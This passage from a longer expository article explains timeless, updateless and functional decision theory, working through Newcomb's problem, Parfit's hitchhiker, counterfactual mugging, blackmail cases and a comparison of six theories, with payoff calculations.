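Andy's state at 7 a.m. also has arrows to both choices, because it explains why Andy and his copy run the same computation. But someone who knew every detail of that state might be unable to work out what Andy will do and still expect the two choices to match. The node at the top accounts for this expectation, as the unknown product did for the calculators.

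If Andy follows CDT, he changes only his own choice at 8 a.m. and leaves the left-hand side alone. If he follows TDT, he changes the node at the top, which is the output of the computation he shares with the copy. If that output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters fill the closed box, and Andy leaves with $1,000,000. If it is "both boxes", the copy takes both, the closed box stays empty, and Andy leaves with $1,000. Under TDT, Andy therefore takes one box because that output leaves him with more money.

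*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* puts the rule in a sentence: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". As a formula, the agent picks the output A for which this sum is highest:

Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is the utility of each. The arrow with a box means "if this were so, that would follow". The agent finds the probability of each outcome by setting the output node to A and following the graph's arrows. CDT's formula has the same form, but with a physical act in place of the computation's output.

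If a predictor is reliable but doesn't run an exact copy of the computation, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. When the forecast is right 99% of the time, TDT then gives each choice the same expected value as EDT does. He calls this use of an arrow somewhat ad hoc, since causal diagrams were not designed to represent relations between mathematical facts. He postponed the full formal statement of the theory because he wanted to add steps related to Jeffrey's idea of ratification.

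### Cooperating with a copy and chewing the gum

In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the output node has an arrow to each prisoner's choice. Setting the node changes both choices, so a TDT agent cooperates. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already argued that people who reason alike should cooperate, an idea he called "superrationality". Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of this idea.

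This lets other agents exploit TDT agents that can't distinguish them from fellow TDT agents. On the day *Ingredients* appeared, Wei Dai described a game in which a predictor has built two TDT programs and asks the player to submit a third. Two of the three, picked at random, play a single prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose the player submits a CDT program. A TDT program is equally likely to face the other TDT program or the CDT program, so its expected payoff is 2.5 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and it cooperates. The CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a third TDT program would have received 5.

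Yudkowsky replied that he had designed TDT for cases where the other party responds directly to what the agent does. In Dai's game, the TDT programs respond instead to how the submitted program decides, and Yudkowsky had no general treatment of such cases.

The gum problem, in which a gene causes throat abscesses and makes people chew gum, though gum protects everyone who chews it, requires a more elaborate diagram. To explain why the gene would be linked to people's considered decisions, Yudkowsky imagines that people without the gene are evidential agents who avoid gum, and that people with it decide by a different computation, which leads them to chew. The diagram has an arrow from the gene to the throat, and the gene also determines which computation a person runs. But there is no arrow from the gene to the *output* of either computation, because a gene can't change the result of a fully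 specified calculation any more than it can change what 678 × 987 equals.

Louie runs the chewers' computation and isn't certain whether he has the gene. If he sets the output to "avoid gum", everyone who runs that computation avoids gum. Their genes stay the same, but they lose the protection of chewing. If he thinks the chance that he has the gene is one half, his risk of death is 48.5% if he chews and 55% if he doesn't. Chewing lowers his risk whatever that chance is. TDT recommends vanilla in Newcomb's Soda for the same reason, since a random draw decided who got which soda.

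*Ingredients* includes a step much like the tickle defence, in which the agent takes into account the known starting state of her computation, so whatever shaped her gives her no further evidence about her choice. Unlike the tickle defence, this step doesn't lead her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast depends on the computation's output, and she can know the starting state without knowing the output.

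### Yudkowsky's case for imagining alternatives this way

Once the agent has acted, all the theories agree about what follows from her act, but they disagree about what would have followed from the acts she rejected. Yudkowsky concedes that EDT, CDT and TDT are equally impossible to falsify, because nobody can observe what would have followed from those acts. He offers other grounds for preferring TDT.

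A TDT agent, unlike a causal decision theorist, describes herself as she would describe anyone else. Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches a thousand rounds of Newcomb's problem. When another player takes only one box, Bob confidently predicts that it contains a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he cuts the causal arrows leading into his choice in his model and concludes that his choice has no connection with the contents of the box. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

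He shows how this could cost Bob money. Suppose the closed box was full in 63 of the last 100 rounds, and Bob is offered a third button that takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet, which pays $500 if the closed box is full. If Bob takes his own chance of a full box to be 63%, the bet looks worth $215 (0.63 × $500 − $100). But pressing the button means taking both boxes, so the closed box is almost certainly empty and Bob will almost certainly lose his $100.

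Bob can avoid the loss if he predicts his own decision first. Knowing that he is a causal theorist, he expects to take both boxes, infers that the closed one is empty and declines the bet. The example shows that an agent who follows CDT needs accurate self-knowledge to choose well here, but not that Bob should take one box.

Yudkowsky's argument from consistency is stronger, at least for exact copies. To think "the box would still have been empty if I had taken only one", Andy has to imagine that he and his copy get different results from the same computation, which is like imagining that 678 × 987 has different values in Mongolia and on Neptune.

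A TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds. Her computation has only one possible output, so every alternative she considers, except the one she ends up choosing, is impossible. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that she doesn't yet know which of these worlds are impossible, whereas the causal agent could have spotted the contradiction in the world he imagines. This argument works well for Andy but less well for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, because a wrong forecast is then unlikely but not contradictory.

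Yudkowsky also argues that TDT's predictions are easier to test. If a TDT agent takes both boxes one day out of curiosity, she finds $1,000, as she expected. A causal agent who believes the closed box is empty expects nothing from taking it alone, but if he tries it he finds a million. Yudkowsky offers a good reply on the causal theorist's behalf, which is that the proper experiment is for some outside force unknown to the predictor to press the one-box button for the agent. The closed box will then be empty, as CDT predicts. Each side has chosen an experiment that its own theory passes. The outside force removes the link between the agent's reasoning and her act, and the two sides disagree about whether she may rely on that link.

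Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that agents who imagine their alternatives in the timeless way end up richer.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In these problems the agent chooses before she learns how the predictor has treated her, but the hitchhiker described by the philosopher Derek Parfit has already received the ride when deciding whether to pay for it.

He is stranded without money, and the driver can't enforce his promise to pay her $1,000 in the city. Suppose that she judges correctly 99% of the time whether someone will pay, and that being left behind would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Before he meets her, the two policies are worth:

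- paying on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- refusing on arrival: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

Once the hitchhiker reaches the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the $1,000, since paying would neither cause his rescue nor give him new evidence about it. The driver has probably predicted this, so followers of either theory tend to be left in the desert.

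Yudkowsky considers Parfit's hitchhiker the best reply to the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. In his version, the driver spends $20 on food and gas and hopes to be paid $100. She has no opinion about how people ought to reason, and only wants to avoid rescuing someone who won't pay after reaching the city.

Nor does the problem depend on a superhuman predictor. Yudkowsky likes to imagine that the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who spent decades studying facial expressions. If a blush or a hesitation gives away even a little about what the hitchhiker will do, CDT will slightly misjudge the value of being someone who pays. (A reputation is another matter. If the hitchhiker pays so that drivers will trust him in future, CDT can approve, because paying causes the trust.)

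*Ingredients* lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that TDT solves and both CDT and EDT fail. The solution should go as follows. In the desert, the driver tries to work out what the man will do once he is safe in the city. When he gets there, he runs the same computation. Its output node therefore has one arrow to her forecast and another to his choice whether to pay. Setting the node to "refuse" saves him $1,000, but it also changes her forecast, and then she probably leaves him behind.

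The difficulty is that he can see she did not leave him behind.

### What TDT does with an observation

LessWrong's entry on timeless decision theory (TDT), last edited by Abram Demski in February 2025, says a TDT agent updates on her observations before she calculates expected utility. She considers the consequences of her computation's output only within the branch she is in, so she ignores any benefit in other branches. The entry calls this updating the theory's fundamental mistake, yet it also lists Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems where TDT wins.

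These statements seem to conflict. If the hitchhiker considers only the branch in which he has been rescued, he is rescued whatever output he supposes, so refusing to pay saves him $1,000. The same reasoning leads an agent to take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, which has the same structure. Seeing the million corresponds to reaching the city, and the visible $1,000 corresponds to the fare.

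Yudkowsky clearly did not want that result. He writes that any reflectively consistent theory would leave the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb. A theory is reflectively consistent if an agent who follows it would not wish to replace it with another. But his general argument for TDT doesn't quite cover these cases. It concerns problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent decides, not on how she reasons, and he counts only decisions that she definitely faces at some point. A hitchhiker who dies in the desert never faces the decision about paying. Yudkowsky also places the hitchhiker's case outside this class, but for a different reason. He says that some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe that they will keep their word, so the payoff doesn't depend only on the decision.

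The formula in *Ingredients* could support either answer. Under it, the agent sets the output of her computation and works out what would follow, given the rest of the universe. The answer depends on whether "the rest of the universe" includes the fact that the hitchhiker has been rescued.

If it does, the rescue stays fixed when the hitchhiker changes the output. On this reading, TDT recommends refusing to pay the driver and taking both transparent boxes.

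Pearl's usual method for questions about what would have happened gives a different result. Suppose a woman slipped on the wet sidewalk, and someone asks whether she would have slipped if it had been dry. The method treats her fall as evidence about background facts, such as how worn her shoes were. It then keeps those facts fixed, changes the sidewalk to dry, and recalculates whether she falls instead of holding her fall fixed too.

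The hitchhiker can treat his rescue in the same way. He uses it as evidence about the driver, then changes the output and recalculates whether she would have picked him up. If he began with even odds that he would pay, the chance that she misjudged him is still 1% after the rescue. Paying is then worth −$10,990 and refusing −$990,000, the same as before he met her. On this reading, TDT recommends paying the driver and leaving the $1,000 in the transparent box.

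This reading fits what Yudkowsky wrote about both problems, and it would explain how the LessWrong entry can describe TDT as a theory that updates and still credit it with solving the hitchhiker's problem. Its weakness is that a hitchhiker who is almost certain he will refuse to pay will take his rescue as a sign that the driver misjudged him. He will then conclude that she would have rescued him even if he was going to refuse, and so he refuses. EDT had a similar problem with the cosmic ray, where a bad belief about one's own future choice could sustain itself.

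An agent following either reading refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where the coin has landed heads and the predictor asks for money that can bring her nothing. The rescue depended on the output of the hitchhiker's computation, so changing that output could undo it. But the coin shows heads whatever the agent's output, and the reward was available only on tails.

In July 2009, a month before he published his sketch of TDT, *Ingredients*, Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general theory that recommended paying. He thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, since an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. He wanted to decide as if he did not know how the coin had landed, but had no formal way to do so. *Ingredients* credits Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov, who had come up with the coin problem independently, with a possible solution in updateless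 decision theory.

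## Updateless decision theory: choosing the policy that was best beforehand

Wei Dai dealt with the coin problem by leaving out the updating step. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent compares her options using her original probabilities, and an observation only tells her which choice she is making. Dai credited Vladimir Nesov with the idea of not updating, and himself with understanding it and stating it more clearly.

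### The world as a program that runs the agent

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI, because an AI could have access to its own source code. This code, S, receives an input X, which contains everything the agent remembers and perceives, and returns an output Y. To choose Y, the agent considers what would follow from each output S could return given X.

Some of the consequences are easy to trace. If a larger program runs S on X as one of its steps, that step now yields Y, and one can follow the effects through the rest of the program. Other consequences depend on logic. The larger program may contain a routine that is written differently from S but always gives the same answers, in which case its behaviour also depends on Y. A predictor's model of the agent is such a routine.

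Dai then treats the physical universe as one of these larger programs, which runs S whenever the agent makes a decision. The agent doesn't know which program describes her universe, so she considers a list of candidates and has preferences about how each of them runs. If what she wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, her preferences can be represented by a weight for each program, which works like a probability, and a utility for each way the program might run.

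McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as a formula. Given the input X, the agent scores each output Y by

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest score. E is a complete history of everything on the list, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that events would take that course if S returned Y on input X. The sum runs over every possible E. Nowhere does the agent cross out the histories that X has ruled out, as she would if she updated.

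M, which Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition", is a placeholder. No agent can work out everything that follows from a given output, and Dai had no general account of how to form beliefs about mathematical facts that one can't yet prove. He also left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The theory therefore yields definite recommendations only where the consequences of each output are fairly obvious, as in most of the puzzles about predictors.

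### How an agent can learn without updating

It may sound as if such an agent ignores what she sees. Dai's example of an urn shows why she doesn't.

The urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that came up, so on average she does best by stating the probabilities she believes. If the first ball is red, an ordinary agent updates and answers 4/9 for the next draw, because four of the nine remaining balls are red.

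The updateless agent still counts every order in which the balls might have come out. In half of them the first ball is white, so nobody asks her what she predicts after a red one. Her answer to that question can't change her score in those orders, so they don't affect which answer is best. In the other half, the second ball is red 4/9 of the time, so her best answer is 4/9. If the second ball is also red, the same reasoning gives 3/8 for the third.

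Updating and not updating can lead to different choices only if something in a branch that the observation rules out depends on what the agent would do in the branch she is in. In nearly all ordinary decisions, nothing does, so the two methods lead to the same choice.

### Counterfactual mugging

The coin problem has that feature, because in Dai's program for it the output S("heads") affects the outcome whichever way the coin lands. On heads it determines whether the agent hands over $100, and on tails it determines whether the predictor, which has worked out what S would return on heads, gives her $10,000. (Later accounts often put the request for money on tails instead, which doesn't change the problem.) Before the toss, the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing, or $4,850 higher if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, so she pays.

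The agent who pays on heads knows how the coin landed. If a bystander offered her a side bet, she would back heads at any odds, since her answer would affect only the heads branch. She pays the predictor because her answer to it also affects the tails branch.

Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently suggested a symmetrical version. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who updates refuses and gets nothing, because the reward depends on what she would have done in a branch that she now knows didn't happen. An updateless agent pays and ends up $9,900 ahead however the coin lands.

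In the original problem, a critic can say that the updateless agent has simply lost $100, but in the symmetrical one the agent who updates does not come out ahead on either side of the coin. The symmetrical problem has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma between the person she is on heads and the person she would have been on tails. Each does $100 better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do far better if both pay than if both refuse. Anyone who thinks it rational to defect against a copy can consistently refuse here too, but they can no longer say that updating protects them from losing out in the branch they are actually in.

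### Numbered copies and the move to policies

Dai soon found a problem that his first version, now known as UDT 1, couldn't solve. A predictor tells the agent that it has copied her and has numbered the copies 1 and 2. She is number 1. Each copy has to choose A or B without talking to the other. They get $10 each if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

These two run the same algorithm, but each has seen a different number, so their choices may not match. They are therefore not copies in the sense that mattered in the prisoner's dilemma.

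Suppose the agent asks what would follow if S returned A on input 1. If that implies that copy 2 also chooses A, she gets nothing, and by symmetry she gets nothing from B either. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, then A earns her $10, but by symmetry so does B, and she has to break the tie. Suppose she does so alphabetically and chooses A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so both get nothing.

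UDT 1 would succeed if the copies' mathematical intuition happened to predict that number 1 would choose A and number 2 would choose B, but nothing in the formula would produce that prediction. Dai had assumed that picking the best output for each input would automatically give the best overall strategy. *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on the theory, quotes his admission that this case was a counterexample.

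His repair, published in 2010, is UDT 1.1. The agent puts her input aside and considers every policy she might follow. As McAllister writes it, she scores each policy f by

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if she were to follow f. Only after finding the best policy does she look at her input and return the output that the policy assigns to it. For the numbered copies there are four policies:

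| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same code and consider the same four policies, so they break the tie in the same way, for example by choosing the policy in the third row. Each copy then looks up its number, and copy 1 chooses A while copy 2 chooses B.

A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests picturing an agent like this by imagining that her designer had unlimited time to write a table of the best response to every input she could receive. Whatever the agent observes, she works out which response the table would have listed and does it.

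The repair is straightforward only if all the agents have the same code and the same goals. Dai suspected that agents with different goals could not reliably reach good and fair outcomes merely by reasoning about how their choices are correlated. He saw little reason to expect this to be enough if it could fail even among agents who wanted the same result.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares brought these ideas together with the diagrams of timeless decision theory and published the result as functional decision theory (FDT). In their formula, P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed and V for the payoff. G is a graph showing what depends on what, including which parts of the world depend on the result of her own decision function. FDT recommends the act a with the highest value of

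E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In the agent's model, the node FDT(P, G, x) represents the output of her decision function on the inputs P, G and x. "Do" is Pearl's operation of setting a node and recalculating whatever depends on it.

The corresponding formula for CDT is

E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

As in the timeless theory, an agent following FDT sets the output of a computation and not just her physical act. CDT's formula holds her observation fixed while she compares her acts, whereas FDT's uses it only to determine which node she sets. If she had seen something else, she would be setting the node for that observation instead.

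This settles whether the agent should hold fixed what she has already seen, which the timeless theory left unclear. Under FDT she doesn't, so she can suppose that if her output were different, her observation might have been different too.

The formula also stops her from changing her mind at the last moment. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, an agent who has settled on one box is nearly sure that it is full, and under Jeffrey's ratification test this gives her a reason to take the other box as well. A functional agent is just as sure, but when she considers taking both, she supposes that her decision function has a different output, which would mean the predictor probably left the first box empty.

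### Two full boxes

The difference is clearest in the transparent Newcomb problem, where a 99% accurate predictor supplies the million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Suppose she sees the million. CDT and EDT both compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and she takes both boxes. Under FDT she evaluates two outputs for the observation "full":

- leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
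- take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The last term in each line covers the cases where she finds the second box empty. She then takes both boxes and gets $1,000, since the predictor in this version ignores what she would do when the box is empty.

She therefore leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that FDT treats what she sees as irrelevant and considers what the box would contain under different assumptions about FDT's recommendation. He adds that a full account would have to explain how to calculate probabilities under an assumption that is logically impossible, since the theory can recommend only one of the two acts.

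Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same choice, so Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. One possible reason is that the driver has saved a life and seems to deserve the money, whereas nobody feels they are betraying a predictor. If so, the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay may come more from gratitude than from decision theory, and it gives less support to taking one box in the transparent case than Yudkowsky and Soares would like.

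### An empty box and $1,000 beside it

The agent who leaves $1,000 beside a full box still gets $1 million. Gary Drescher, who introduced the transparent problem in his book *Good and Real* (2006), also has a stricter version. In it, the predictor fills the box only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 *whether the box looks full or empty*. The predictor makes the wrong decision 1% of the time.

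Two observations are now relevant, so there are four policies:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the $1,000 | leaves the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| leaves the $1,000 | takes the $1,000 | $10,990 |
| takes both | leaves the $1,000 | $10,010 |
| takes both | takes the $1,000 | $11,000 |

The first policy does far better. It pays $1,000,000 in 99 cases out of 100. In the other case, the predictor has made a mistake, and the agent sees an empty box with $1,000 next to it, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

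Anyone who plans to make an exception for the empty box is following the second policy, and a predictor this accurate will nearly always predict it. The exception costs $979,010 on average. Drescher argues that it is rational to give up the $1,000, and he saw the similarity to Nesov's coin problem. In both cases the agent gives up a small sum for a large one she would have received if a random event, either the coin toss or the predictor's error, had gone differently.

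If the predictor never erred, nobody with the first policy would ever see an empty box, so nobody would have to carry out the costly part of the policy. Because real predictors make mistakes, some people with this policy will see an empty box and have to leave the money.

The table also shows why it helps to choose both responses together. Suppose that an agent takes the $1,000 whatever she sees, as in the bottom row. Changing either response alone makes her worse off, because the predictor rewards her only if she changes both. If she chose each response separately, and was more than 99.999% sure that her other response would be to take the money, she would keep taking it. If she were slightly less sure, she would stop, since even a small chance of the million outweighs the thousand.

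Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that ranks policies, but they use the simpler formula because it is easier to explain. As far as they can tell, the choice between the two forms matters only in dilemmas with several agents. Drescher's problem seems to be an exception, at least for an agent with such an extreme belief about herself.

### Refusing a blackmailer who has already acted

A branch can cost the agent much more than this. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would ruin both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and the agent then gets a letter.

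Once they receive the blackmail letter, agents who follow CDT or EDT pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000, which makes them safe to blackmail. An agent who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never runs the program on her.

Now suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 9 out of every 10,000 people who would refuse. The two policies cost:

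- paying: $1,000 every time, because the blackmailer always goes ahead
- refusing: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average

FDT recommends refusing, even to an agent who already holds the letter and can work out that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that the program is running. She then loses $1,000,000 when $1,000 would have saved it, because the policy of refusing was better by $100 on average. If the blackmailer misjudged 11 people in 10,000, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and the same agent would pay.

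So what the agent should do about a program that is already running depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes about people who refuse. Someone who updates will find that bizarre, because the blackmailer has already gone ahead in this branch. A follower of FDT will answer that the mistake rate determines how many letters a refuser receives, and that the purpose of refusing is to receive very few.

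### Why its defenders accept the costly branches

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that these are "odd conclusions". Their main defence is that people who act on them end up with more. The transparent box is nearly always full for followers of FDT and empty for followers of CDT and EDT. They argue that everyone in the dispute should be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since she will get more of what she wants. They think it would then be strange to call some other theory the rational one and have to hide its textbooks from her.

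The comparison is between average results over all the branches. In any single branch that calls for a costly act, the follower of FDT ends up with less than she could have had. The argument therefore appeals most to someone who already thinks a way of deciding should be judged by its results across all the branches.

They also point out that an updateless agent never has to pay to avoid information. An evidential agent about to face the transparent boxes would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, for the same reason she pays to stay ignorant in Optional Newcomb. An updateless agent doesn't need one, because any choice she could make without looking is also a policy she can follow after looking, by doing the same thing whatever she sees. This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about riches, since even people who would take both boxes tend to think a rational agent shouldn't have to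 avoid free, accurate information.

The agent also doesn't need to commit herself beforehand, because she acts as she would have committed herself to act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* recommends describing this as something like cooperating with one's past self, which may make the same verdicts less surprising.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that functional agents succeed by deluding themselves, since they behave as if they could control the past or the results of mathematical functions. They reply that causal agents do much the same thing. If the world is deterministic, a causal agent can perform only one act, but she still deliberates by imagining herself performing others. They think it is no more suspicious for an agent to imagine her decision function giving a different output.

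Some defenders make the payments less strange by supposing that the other branches are real. Dai suggests that a general decision theory should by default assume the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Drescher makes the more modest claim that if a quantum event decides the toss, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, then both results occur and someone receives the $10,000. The $100 would then have bought something, but this would not yet explain why a purely selfish agent on heads should pay, because the person who benefits is a counterpart she will never meet.

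Yudkowsky was at first uncomfortable with Dai's algorithm, even though it solved his problem. Taken at face value, he wrote, it was "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". Its effect on how an agent reasons about who she might be bothered him. Suppose that an agent wakes in a red room after a fair coin has decided how many people wake up. On tails, only she wakes. On heads, one copy of her wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies (a one followed by a googol of zeros) wake in green rooms.

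If a woman who wakes in a red room thinks of herself as randomly chosen from the people who exist, the color is overwhelming evidence that the coin landed tails, because if it had landed heads she would almost certainly have woken in a green room. An updateless agent still bets as if the chance of tails were one half, because someone in a red room places the bet exactly once whichever way the coin lands, so each outcome keeps its original weight.

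An agent who updates can reach the same figure by adopting the Self-Indication Assumption, which makes a possibility more likely in proportion to the number of observers it contains. The enormous number of people if the coin lands heads then exactly offsets the tiny chance of being the one in the red room. Yudkowsky thought that the algorithm required either accepting this assumption or giving up that kind of reasoning altogether. But he also saw that an agent who expected to meet people like Nesov's coin-tosser would want to behave as the algorithm recommends. He concluded that unless somebody could find an even simpler algorithm that did the same, "we may have to accept it".

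## The three theories on the same problems

Here is what each theory recommends in seven of the problems discussed so far. The last column marks each theory's costly branches.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT and FDT | Costly branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box | one box | All but CDT leave $1,000 behind |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | All but CDT forgo $1,000 |
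| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke | smoke | EDT gives up a pleasure worth $1,000 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse | EDT pays $1,000 once the letter has come |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | refuse | refuse | pay, on one reading | pay | UDT, FDT and that reading of TDT pay $1,000 in the city |
| Transparent Newcomb | both boxes | both boxes | leave the $1,000, on one reading | leave the $1,000 | UDT, FDT and that reading of TDT leave $1,000 beside a full box |
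| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | refuse | pay | UDT and FDT pay $100 on heads |

The EDT column describes the theory without the tickle defence or ratification. Under TDT, the householder refuses to pay the termite blackmailer because the output of her computation does not affect whether she has termites.

In all seven problems, CDT picks the act with the higher payoff whatever the predictor, the copy or the lesion has done. The same comparison defines a costly branch, so CDT's absence from the last column is hardly evidence in its favour. CDT loses earlier, when the predictor leaves the box empty or the driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert.

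Yudkowsky and Soares remark that a person could outperform both CDT and EDT by switching between them. She could follow EDT in Newcomb's problem and when playing against her copy, and CDT in the lesion and blackmail problems. But switching can't help her in the hitchhiker's problem, transparent Newcomb or counterfactual mugging, because the two theories give the same answer in each.

### Two questions behind the answers

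MacDermott and colleagues trace these differences to two questions about how an agent calculates. One is what connects her act with an outcome. She can count everything the act is evidence for, only what it physically causes, or whatever depends logically on the output of her decision procedure. The other is whether she updates on what she has observed. The possible answers combine into six theories:

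| Theory | Connection | Updates? | Newcomb | Copy | Transparent Newcomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | evidence | yes | one box | cooperate | both boxes |
| CDT | physical cause | yes | both boxes | defect | both boxes |
| Updateful FDT | logical dependence | yes | one box | cooperate | both boxes |
| Updateless EDT | evidence | no | one box | cooperate | leave the $1,000 |
| Updateless CDT | physical cause | no | one box | defect | leave the $1,000 |
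| FDT | logical dependence | no | one box | cooperate | leave the $1,000 |

(Scott Garrabrant had earlier proposed three distinctions, which would give eight theories. His extra one was whether the agent thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues fold this into the choice between physical and logical causes, since it seems to make no difference to an evidential agent. What she learns about her own act is also evidence about agents like her, and the reverse.)

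In the copy column, only the connection matters. The prisoners observe nothing before they choose, so there is nothing to update on.

In the transparent Newcomb column, only whether the agent updates affects her choice. An agent who follows updateful FDT believes, like a follower of FDT, that the forecast depends logically on her decision. But she holds fixed the million she has seen, compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and takes both boxes. A follower of updateless CDT believes only in physical causes. She compares the two policies as they stood before she saw anything, finds that they are worth $990,010 and $11,000, and leaves the $1,000. So FDT's strangest advice here, to ignore a million dollars in plain view, comes from refusing to update and not from logical dependence.

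A version of CDT that chooses between policies takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. MacDermott and colleagues treat the agent's policy as a fact about her that exists before the forecast and physically influences it. She can therefore count her policy's effect on the closed box, which she could not do if she chose between acts. Her policy has no such influence on a copy's policy.

TDT fits this scheme only partly. On one reading, the hitchhiker's rescue is held fixed, and he reasons like a follower of updateful FDT. On the other, he updates on the rescue before changing the output, and he pays. Counterfactual mugging is therefore a clearer test of whether an agent updates.

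The order of these steps also matters in XOR blackmail. MacDermott and colleagues say that updateful FDT and EDT "intuitively disagree" there. The two theories do disagree if the householder first uses the letter to estimate the probability of termites and then imagines paying, since paying doesn't change that probability. But under the formula for updateful FDT, she imagines paying first and then takes the letter into account. If she receives the letter and pays, the house has no termites, so on a literal reading of the formula she pays, as EDT recommends.

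### Updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT

An evidential agent who doesn't update refuses to pay the termite blackmailer. A follower of plain EDT would also refuse if she had to fix her policy before the letter came. The updateless agent also pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, leaves the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem even when she sees that the other box is full, and pays in counterfactual mugging.

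MacDermott and colleagues find that an updateless evidential agent's choices seem to differ from FDT's only in problems like the smoking lesion, which many philosophers consider badly defined. Even there, her choice depends on how the lesion works. If it only produces a craving, the policy of smoking when one has a craving could be equally common among people with and without the lesion. Adopting that policy would then be no evidence that she has the lesion, so she would smoke. She abstains only if the lesion influences which policy people adopt.

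The practical argument for updateless EDT is that an agent can apply it using only records of how agents with various policies fared. To apply ordinary EDT, she can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they saw, did and received. CDT requires an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way that the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign whole decision rules. FDT requires her to know how the world would differ if every instance of her decision function gave another output, and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain how to find this out, even in principle. They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

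That conclusion is persuasive for the problems in the table, but only if we set aside the smoking lesion. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair replaces the lesion with a more realistic example. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes infected rats less afraid of cats, and some researchers have speculated that it also makes people fond of cats. If so, an agent following plain EDT might avoid cats because liking them would suggest that she is infected.

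Dai's own theory is hard to place among the six. He intended it to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues think its notion of dependence is closer to FDT's, because his theory seems to recommend smoking. Neither his theory nor FDT has a full formal definition that would settle this.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter found in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) that EDT also has two natural extensions to problems in which an agent makes a series of choices and learns something after each, while CDT has only one. An agent using EDT can treat either her next act or her whole remaining policy as evidence about facts hidden from her.

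### When the problem makes sense

Some versions of transparent Newcomb are inconsistent. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000, and its forecasts are nearly always right. An agent could resolve to take the $1,000 if the box is full and leave it if the box is empty. The forecast would be wrong in both cases, so an accurate predictor of this kind can't exist.

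The philosopher Christopher Meacham avoids the contradiction by forbidding such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change the predictor so that it forecasts only what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*. The stubborn agent would take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and its forecast is correct. They recommend more generally that a forecast should depend on the agent's decision rule, which exists before she sees anything, and not on the decision she makes after seeing the result of the forecast. Otherwise the forecast and the decision each depend on the other, and there may be no set of probabilities that satisfies both dependencies.

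### How accurate the predictor must be

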